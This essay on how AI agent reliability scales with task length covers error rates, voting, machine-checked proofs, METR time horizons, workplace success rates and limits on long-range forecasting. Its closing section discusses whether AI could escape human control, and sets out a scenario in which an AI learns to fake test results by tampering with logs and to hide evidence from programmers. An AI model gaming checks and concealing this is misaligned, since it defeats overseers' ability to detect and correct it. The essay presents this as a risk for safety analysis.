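Errors must also differ from one attempt to the next. When the researchers ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than would happen by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Many of these shared errors came from rambling or badly formatted answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The researchers therefore threw out long or misformatted answers instead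 of repairing them, which removed some of the shared errors.

When a task is split this finely, each request receives only the current position, so if a wrong move wins the vote, later requests lack the history that would reveal it. *LEAD* (2026), which tested step-by-step execution on the Tower of Hanoi and a similar puzzle with coloured pieces, calls this type of problem a "no-recovery bottleneck".

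### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs are a harder test than the Tower of Hanoi, because no single strategy supplies every step. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from what came before. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete proof of that theorem in Lean, which a team of agents wrote in 11 days. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting results, according to Anthropic's technical account. If each theorem had a 0.1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, and the proof needed all of them, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be less than one in a trillion.

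A wrong step in Lean wastes an agent's time but rarely survives into the finished proof, so the share of errors caught in the repair formula is close to 100%. Each proved theorem also works like one of Hora's assemblies, because the agents kept it in a separate file and could build on it without proving it again. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for years, compiled the agents' code and confirmed in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it checks out.

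Checking every step with Lean was not enough by itself, since Lean doesn't check how agents manage the plan. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), early attempts failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and repeated one another's work. The Prove2Me platform solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements it has been split into, so an agent can look up what is ready to prove.

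An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 later needed less help, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). A team of 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof, so part of the plan was already made.

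Checking can also expose a fault in the plan an agent is given. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result has 43.1 million lines. The agents began from a plan based on the published papers, but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (2026) that one published argument had a problem, so they took a different route.

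Even Lean is fallible. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in Lean to get a bogus proof a few lines long past the checker. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Like von Neumann's vote counter, the checker limits how reliable the result can be. The bug gives little reason to doubt the Fermat proof that Buzzard examined, because he found that it faithfully follows the published mathematics.

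Proofs that have not been checked by machine depend on careful readers. Buzzard notes that some papers rely on results that are "known to the experts", and expects machine checking to reveal exactly what those papers assume. Lean would also normally reject a proof with a wrong sign before other work could rely on the result.

### When teams of agents add errors

In the Fermat project, agents could safely use one another's results because Lean had checked them. Most teams have no such safeguard. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with several kinds of team, including teams whose agents never communicate and teams with a coordinator that divides up and monitors the work. Its error amplification factor is a team's error rate divided by a single agent's. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites factors of 17.2 for teams whose agents never communicate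 and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator.

These numbers are easy to misread. A team can fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time. The 2025 study defines a second amplification factor, which estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, and it's unclear from the citation which of the two is meant.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* explains the difference between the two kinds of team with a simple model. Each of n agents does one part of a job and makes an error with chance p, and a single surviving error spoils the result. If the coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the job fails with chance

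1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

The repair formula applies here too, with agents in place of steps. A drop from 17.2 to 4.4 would mean that the coordinator caught about three-quarters of the errors. If ten agents each make an error 2% of the time, such a coordinator would cut the failure rate from 18% to 5%.

But a single agent that did all ten parts itself would face the same ten risks. In this model, errors multiply because the job has many parts, not because a team does it. Real teams can also fail in other ways. One agent may build on another's wrong result, or two may make incompatible changes. Agents can also use up the resources they share. When Martin and colleagues put 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

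### Errors that every attempt shares

Voting can't remove an error that an agent makes every time. Suppose its 1% step error rate consists of 0.9% random slips and 0.1% errors that recur in every attempt. Voting can eliminate nearly all the slips, but on the steps with recurring errors, every vote is for the wrong answer. The 500-step plan therefore succeeds at most 61% of the time, however many votes the agent collects.

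Such errors may be common in practice. GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, and a vote among failed runs can't produce a success. Agreement between attempts is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, unless there is reason to think the attempts would go wrong in different ways.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the request between attempts or using different models. This helps to the extent that the new attempts fail on different steps. Two models that learned the same false fact from the same websites will both repeat it, and if one checks the other's work, it will approve the mistake. Similarly, an agent that has misunderstood what the teacher wants will probably check its own grades against that misunderstanding. Running a student's program is a better check, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

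### When success is a matter of judgement

Some work has no equivalent of running the program. Nobody can compile a business strategy to find out whether it is sound, and a reviewer who dislikes a paragraph may be wrong about it. It is then hard even to measure what share of errors a checker catches, because people disagree about which things are errors. (METR's tests largely avoid this difficulty by using tasks that a program can score, which limits what they can show about other work.)

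Asking for new attempts until one passes can make a weak checker look better than it is. Suppose half of an agent's drafts are bad, and a reviewer approves 20% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. If the agent redrafts until the reviewer approves, every submitted draft has passed review, but 18% of them are bad. A plan that needs all ten of its submitted drafts to be good would succeed 13% of the time.

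Machine-checked proofs also require judgement. Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so someone has to check that the formal statement means what it should. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is short and Anthropic could compare it with the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. People have much more to read when a theorem rests on hundreds of new definitions.

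A proof can also be correct without being much use to mathematicians. Anthropic acknowledges in its technical account that the Fermat code is not yet in a form that could be accepted into Mathlib. Buzzard is still working on material for Mathlib and on a document to help people explore the modern proof, and an agent can't use Lean to check whether such a document is clear.

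## Whether reliability has risen with capability

Newer AI agents complete much longer tasks than older ones, whether the standard is success half the time or 80% of the time. An agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, can grow because the agent fails less often on tasks it could already do, or because it learns to do tasks it used to fail every time. Only the first would make it more reliable on familiar tasks, and METR's trend doesn't show how much of the growth comes from each.

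### Time horizons since 2019

The table gives METR's horizons for some leading models. The figures come from two versions of its task set, so small differences between models mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | under 1 second | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 5 |
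| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon grew about a hundredfold. The 50% and 80% horizons have mostly grown together, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that when GPT-5 came out, both of its horizons were about a quarter longer than the previous records.

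How fast the 50% horizon has grown depends on the period and the tasks. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every 196 days. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models did worse on the new set and recent ones did better. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose to 3 hours 34 minutes. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

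The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. This growth is consistent with a week-long horizon, since Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of just over five hours in November 2025 would reach 40 hours in ten and a half months. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

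The latest figures are also the least certain. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Most of the human times in the November task set are estimates. For the older tasks, ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would lower GPT-6 Astra's horizon to 17 hours or raise it to 92. It would have little effect on the doubling time, because the ratio between models' horizons would stay the same.

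Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, because tasks between two and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI models. Some of the growth after GPT-4 may therefore have required less improvement than it seems. This can't explain the growth in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the horizon rose from one hour to about 12, well outside that range.

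### Why steady improvement gives exponential growth

The multiplication rule offers a simple explanation for regular doublings. An agent completes half its plans when they have about 0.69/e steps, where e is the step error rate. Suppose developers reduce the error rate by the same proportion every month, so that it halves every d months from a starting value e₀. After t months it is

e = e₀ × 2^(−t/d)

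and the length of plan that the agent completes half the time is

0.69 / e = (0.69 / e₀) × 2^(t/d)

For the length of plan that agents can complete to double every 3.6 months, developers have to cut the error rate by about 17.5% a month or get agents to fix more of their errors. If an agent goes from fixing 90% of its errors to fixing 95%, it halves the number that do damage, even if it makes errors as often as before.

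If the hazard rate falls with task length, as in a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, a smaller improvement doubles the horizon. The hazard rate at every point then needs to drop by only 34%, or about 11% a month over 3.6 months.

If the error rate instead fell by a fixed amount each month, the 50% length would follow a hyperbola. With an error rate that started at 1% and fell by 0.1 percentage points a month, the 50% length would grow from 69 steps to 77 in the first month and from 347 to 693 in the ninth. It would become infinite in the tenth, when the error rate reached zero. METR tried fitting a hyperbola to its data from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better.

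A steady cut in slips is only one possible cause of longer horizons. Suppose an agent always completes 30% of four-hour tasks and always fails the rest. If training teaches it to do another 20% of four-hour tasks, its 50% horizon reaches four hours, but it is no more reliable on the tasks it could already do. GPT-5 always passed or always failed about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so this kind of growth probably accounts for a large part of the trend.

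### Whether the curve has changed shape

In Hamilton's Weibull curves, more capable models had far lower overall hazard rates than older ones. But Hamilton found no link between capability and the shape parameter k. He suggested that scaling up models might reduce their errors without giving them the human pattern, in which the hazard rate falls faster as a task goes on. The estimates of k for older models are weak, because those models failed at nearly everything longer than a few minutes.

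The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon also measures the curve's shape, with a higher ratio meaning a shallower curve. For OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the ratio stayed between 4.3 and 6.8 with no clear trend. It was about 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 14 for Claude Opus 4.6.

This could be the start of a change in shape, or a few odd failures could explain it. Excluding Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, METR's figures give a ratio below five, about the same as for older models.

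The LessWrong analysis that gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes is more optimistic. It defines an agent's horizon as the task length up to which the agent beats METR's human testers. Before Opus 4.5 came out, this horizon was doubling every 1.9 months, much faster than the 50% horizon. According to the analysis, the slope of the agents' curves had been approaching the human slope and had now basically reached it. But the trend in slopes is noisy, and across all companies it is statistically significant only with Opus 4.5 included. If well-paid people would succeed on half of METR's longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon by this definition falls to 36 minutes.

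We can illustrate how much a change in shape would matter with an agent that has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, counting a working month as 160 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Shape of the curve | 1-hour task | 1-month task | 1-year task |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 98% | 6% | one in a quadrillion |
| k = 0.6 | 93% | 20% | 0.07% |
| k = 0.37, as for METR's testers | 84% | 31% | 5% |

Moving from k = 0.6 to the human value would make a year-long task about 70 times more likely to succeed, but it would more than double the failure rate on one-hour tasks. A longer horizon raises the success rate on both. If k stayed at 0.6 and the horizon grew tenfold, to 400 hours, a year-long task would have a 16% chance of success. Another year of growth at METR's latest rate would therefore achieve more than a change to the human value of k.

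If k never improved, people would still be more reliable than agents on long enough tasks. Using the testers' 50% horizon of an hour and a half, people overtake an agent with horizon h (in hours) and k = 0.6 at a length of

(h^0.6 / 1.5^0.37)^(1/0.23)

where 0.23 is the difference between the two values of k. For GPT-5 this gives about four and a half hours, the same as the crossing point in the fitted curves. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon it gives nearly 8,000 hours, or four working years, and every further doubling of the horizon moves it about sixfold. These lengths are far beyond any that METR has tested, and the testers had reasons to give up. But if the formula is even roughly right, agents could overtake people on most projects without their curve ever becoming as shallow.

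### Success on work that OpenAI delegates

All of these curves come from tasks chosen for a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines tasks that its researchers gave to agents. The first two rows below show how often agents completed them without anyone stepping in, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last row squares the success rate on the shorter tasks, which gives the rate a constant hazard rate would predict for tasks twice as long.

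| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 4 to 8 hours, predicted from the shorter tasks | 5% | 21% |

In both March and October, agents did better on the longer tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. A Weibull curve fitted through each month's two results has a shape parameter k of 0.47 in March and 0.44 in October. Success rates rose a great deal while the shape of the curve hardly changed, in line with Hamilton's finding. The same curves put the 50% horizon at about 35 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled every 3.7 months. This is nearly the same as METR's rate, though the March horizon is an extrapolation to tasks shorter than those in the table.

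Researchers' choices about what to delegate could produce much of this pattern. Suppose an agent would succeed on 21% of all tasks of four to eight hours, as predicted, because it succeeds on 45% of the two-fifths that suit it and 5% of the rest. If researchers delegate all the suitable tasks but only 22% of the others, the agent's recorded success rate is 35%. People have more reason to be selective with long tasks, where a failure wastes more time, so selection would raise the recorded success rate more for long tasks than for short ones.

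The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so some of the rise since March could also be due to researchers getting better at picking work that agents can do. But a changing mix could also hide progress. In an earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI found that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that agents were succeeding more often.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI reports that the September charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, such a chart shows a 50% success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

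The kind of work affected agents' success more than doubling its length did. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved checking on a model's training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a model once it is trained. A job's length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether to delegate it to an agent.

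OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day. A system capable of sometimes completing a three-day task can still be unreliable, failing most of the half-day tasks that people give it.

### How far benchmarks overstate reliability

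Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google that benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam estimated METR's 80% horizon for the companies' models using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These estimates were 33 times the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times the horizon on Google's. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, were more than 110 times too high by the same standard.

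Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Horizons this short are compatible with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The Weibull curve through OpenAI's October results falls to 80% success at about ten minutes.

Critics objected that some delegated tasks may be impossible, for instance because the agent lacks access to something it needs. This matters a lot at an 80% success rate, because a few impossible tasks use up most of the permitted failures. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 18 minutes instead of ten. If a fifth were impossible, it would be 35 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain only part of a 33-fold gap.

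A bigger problem with the comparison is that the human times may refer to different kinds of people. METR times people who are new to the code, and on its own software its staff were between 5 and 18 times faster than outsiders. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the project, a task it rates at one hour may be one that METR would rate at 5 to 18 hours. Correcting for this would shrink a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. The correction is rough because it is based on a handful of problems in one organisation's code.

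Critics also questioned whether the Epoch Capabilities Index is the right measure, and suggested that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies in Naam's data. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, which Naam calls irresponsible. Its closest published figure is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led, which rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Leading a task means doing most of it under supervision, so this figure measures how much work people entrust to Claude, not how often Claude gets it right.

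Some of the gap is surely real. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than ordinary work, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam is therefore right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't justify handing over a week's work. Naam's claim that progress at work is also much slower than the forecasts is less secure. It is based on the 80% horizon from June to October, whereas OpenAI's success rates from March to October imply a 50% horizon that grew about as fast as METR's.

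### Work that people have to judge

Agents learn coding and mathematics partly by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check whether an answer is right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several benchmarks sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

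METR's November update included tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models had still improved at this task, as METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

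Results on freelance work are more encouraging. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test where agents attempt real paid projects and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

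That is a 27-fold increase in the odds of success in 13 months. On a logistic curve with β = 1, where doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success, it would correspond to the horizon doubling every 2.7 months. This is strong evidence that recent progress extends beyond tasks a program can score. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because an agent that produces professional work on 41% of projects fails on the other 59%, and a client can't necessarily tell beforehand which projects will fail.

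Employers may also want more than one good result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

### Consistency across repeated runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, measured reliability separately from average success. The researchers tested 14 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of whether an agent behaves the same way across runs, copes with small changes in its task or surroundings, fails predictably, and avoids serious harm when it fails. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

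Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose two agents each succeed in 75% of runs. The first always completes the same three-quarters of the tasks and fails the rest, while the second has a 75% chance on every task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 75% of the tasks, compared with about 24% for the second. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it has already done well, but it would have to check every result from the second.

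An agent can also become less consistent because it is improving. Suppose it always completes 40 tasks out of a hundred and never completes the other 60, so its results are the same in every run. If it then learns to complete 30 of those 60 some of the time, it is more capable, but its results on those 30 now vary between runs. Consistency may therefore have risen only slightly in part because the models had half learned many new tasks. The study came out in February 2026 and doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether consistency has since caught up with capability.

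*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks a related question: when a model fails, does it fail the same way each time? The researchers ran models repeatedly on the same problems and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but all of it is variance because the model's average answer is right. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's incoherence.

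In every task and model measured, failures were more incoherent when models spent longer reasoning or acting. Difficulty could be part of the reason, since harder problems take longer, but incoherence also rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same problem. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence only slightly.

Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks. On hard tasks, results varied between experiments, and in several settings larger models were less coherent. In the same study, small models were trained to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards a target. As model size increased, the ability to locate the target improved faster than the ability to move towards it consistently.

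Incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it rises whenever squared bias falls by a larger proportion than variance. A larger model can therefore be more incoherent without making more random errors. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 has an incoherence of 40%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an incoherence of 67%, although it makes half as much random error and less than a third as much error overall.

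A shift from bias to variance would help long plans where the agent can try a step several times and take a vote, since voting works only on errors that differ between attempts. But it would be a problem for steps that the agent can take only once, such as sending an email, because past success would be a weaker guide to what the agent will do next.

### Planning measured apart from execution

Most of this evidence doesn't separate planning from execution. OpenAI's success rates probably reflect execution more than planning, since Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. The machine-checked proofs depended on a checker to catch bad steps, so they can't show how often the agents would have gone wrong without it.

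*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates planning from execution by having a fixed coding agent carry out the experiments. The model under test decides which experiments to run and draws the conclusions, so a newer model can't score higher by writing better code. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

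Planning has therefore improved quickly too, at least for this kind of research. However, a model that reaches a good result with less computing power could still go badly wrong on some attempts, so efficiency doesn't measure its chance of success. The test also lets the model replan, because it sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next.

That feedback may explain why Claude Opus 5.5 could beat experts at choosing experiments even though models' designs for new AI tests were still of no use to METR. A failed experiment shows that the model's idea was wrong, but a badly designed test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, and the model may get no sign of the problem until one of METR's researchers reads the test.

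## Limits set by an unpredictable world

A sensible plan can fail even when every step goes right, because the world changes in a way nobody foresaw. A restaurant can pick a good site, hire well and open on time, then close because the city digs up the street. This kind of risk depends more on how long a plan takes than on how many steps it has. If outside events have a 2% chance of ruining a project in any month, a project that takes people a year has about a 22% chance of failing for this reason. An agent that did the same work in a month would face only a 2% chance. But working faster doesn't help much when a plan has to wait for a building to go up or a law to pass. Whether a more capable agent would do better on those plans depends partly on how far ahead it could predict events.

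### Diminishing returns to foresight

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields and may be able to pursue strategies lasting years, but they doubt it would have much of an advantage in such strategies. Forecasting errors grow over longer periods until no method beats a simple rule of thumb. A detailed simulation of the atmosphere predicts tomorrow's weather far better than the seasonal average does, but for a day three months away the average is about as good.

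Barak later told a critic that long-run outcomes have a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures, and a chaotic part, which in the long run is just noise. If the two kinds of error are independent, they combine as

typical error = √(avoidable error² + noise²)

Suppose a company forecasts its sales with a trend line. The forecast has an avoidable error of 8%, and noise causes an error of 4% for next month's sales and 40% for sales in ten years. An AI that halves the avoidable error cuts the typical error by 37% for next month, but by less than 2% for ten years ahead. This assumes that the avoidable error stays at 8%. If it grew as fast as the noise, the AI would keep its advantage. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of the long-run error is avoidable.

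Barak and Edelman count a goal as short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a piece of software or the design of a bridge. A task that is long by METR's measure can therefore be short-term by this definition. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, would take people years, but a computer can check each step immediately. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

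They also expect long-term strategies to be hard to learn. If any step of a practice run can lead to a dead end, the chances of getting past each step multiply, so very few long runs reach the reward at the end and the AI has little success to learn from. Agents' time horizons have grown greatly since 2022, but mostly on tasks whose results a program can check, so this growth doesn't show whether AI can learn long-term strategy.

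Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weak. In Swedish army entrance tests, future doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. They infer that processing information quickly matters less in jobs with longer horizons. But doctors may score higher than mayors because medical schools, unlike voters, select for test scores. Among the chief executives in the same data, those who ran larger companies scored higher.

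AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that the best possible forecast of a chaotic system needn't take less skill as it looks further ahead, because finding good rules of thumb for such a system is itself difficult. However, each increase in intelligence improves the forecast less. On this view, the gap between people and a very capable AI on long-range questions would be smaller than one might expect, but nobody has shown that it would be close to zero.

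### The forecast limit

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If someone measures the starting position with a small error, the error after time t is

initial error × e^(Lt)

where L is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when this reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives

length of usable forecast = (1/L) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

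Because of the logarithm, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds 6.9/L to the forecast, however long it was before.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. If we count time in bounces, L is ln(5), or 1.61. The table below uses a tolerance of 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a disk.

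| Initial error | Length of usable forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.4 bounces |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.7 bounces |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the size of an atom | 12 bounces |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds 4.3 bounces to the forecast. Improving execution helps much more, since an agent that cuts its error rate per step a thousandfold can complete plans a thousand times as long. Forecasters also can't keep improving their measurements forever. At very small scales, heat and quantum effects create uncertainty, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that no amount of intelligence could remove all of it.

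How much this matters depends on L. AI Impacts puts the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days. For chaotic activity in neurons, 1/L is typically less than a second, so measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by less than seven seconds. For the churning of rock inside the Earth, 1/L is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos is no obstacle to any human plan. Averages can also stay predictable when details don't. For example, weather records show how many wet days April usually has, even though nobody can predict today whether it will rain on a given day next April.

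Barak and Edelman say that they use "chaotic" loosely, and the formula alone doesn't give a date beyond which a company's strategy is useless. Somebody would first have to measure L for an economy or a government, and it isn't clear that errors there grow exponentially.

### Growth that doesn't even out

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, replied that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Chaos erases information about the starting point in systems that stay within bounds. The temperature in Paris, for example, fluctuates within a fixed range, so today's reading soon becomes useless for forecasting. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on any scale that matters now. They have been growing for a long time, so Kosoy thinks there is ample room for AI to have an advantage in long-term planning.

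An early lead can then grow instead of fading. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 7%, the first will be 2.3 times as large as the second after 30 years, even if neither predicted anything that far ahead.

Barak answered that long-run growth belongs to the predictable part, where a simple rule is hard to beat. That is a good answer about forecasting growth but a weaker one about causing it, because companies can grow at different rates even when a trend line predicts how fast their industry will grow. Barak and Edelman's better defence is that they compared an AI with long-term goals to people who use short-term AI tools. If both companies have equally good AI engineers, the extra three points of growth must come from something else.

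Kosoy also pointed out that processes in the world run at many speeds, and that the state a fast process settles into influences the slower ones. A planner can therefore start with the slow processes and work back to the fast ones. Engineers planning a reservoir can start with how much water a town will need over the next fifty years, work back to how full the reservoir should be in each season, and leave the daily opening of the gates to operators with that week's forecast. The plan can work for fifty years even though nobody can predict rain more than about ten days ahead.

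### Steering instead of predicting

Whoever opens the reservoir's gates is steering, which takes much less foresight than predicting. If an agent can measure a chaotic system and correct its course at regular intervals, errors grow only until the next correction. The largest error is then

initial error × e^(L × time between corrections)

A pinball player who can correct the ball's course only has to predict its path as far as the next correction. Suppose the player could see the ball to within 0.1 millimetres and put it back on course just as precisely after every second bounce. The error would never exceed 2.5 millimetres, however long the game lasted. With a correction only every fifth bounce, the error would reach 31 centimetres, and the correction would come far too late to save the shot.

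AI Impacts similarly argues that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their actions every day. It adds that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. According to a comment on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, the more control one has over outcomes, the less one needs accurate long-range forecasts. Another comment, on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, adds that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

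These replies don't answer all of Barak and Edelman's argument. They were criticizing what they call "three-dimensional chess", elaborate strategies that depend on a long tree of moves and countermoves and may show no measurable progress along the way. Such a strategy gives its planner little feedback for correcting the plan. Correction also fails when feedback comes too late or a step can't be undone. A company that spends five years building a factory may find out only at the end that nobody wants the product.

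But many long-run goals don't need that kind of strategy. A driver can cross a continent without predicting the traffic, by watching the road and adjusting along the way. If AI's advantage lies in tasks with quick feedback, as Barak and Edelman believe, then an agent that adjusts well as it goes could use that advantage to achieve goals that are years away.

### Long-range goals without long-range skill

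Barak and Edelman argued that AI is unlikely to escape human control, because this would require AIs with long-term goals to be far more powerful than other AIs in several important fields. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that AI would probably be best suited to short, well-defined decisions, but thought that an AI with long-term goals could be dangerous even without a special talent for long-range planning.

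This could happen, for example, if programmers train an AI to write software by running its code and checking the results. The AI may learn to fake the results, such as by tampering with logs. If the programmers discover this weeks later and train against it, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that they would eventually catch. In the second case, its goals have begun to include consequences weeks away, and it could pursue them with short-term skills it already has, such as writing code that hides evidence.

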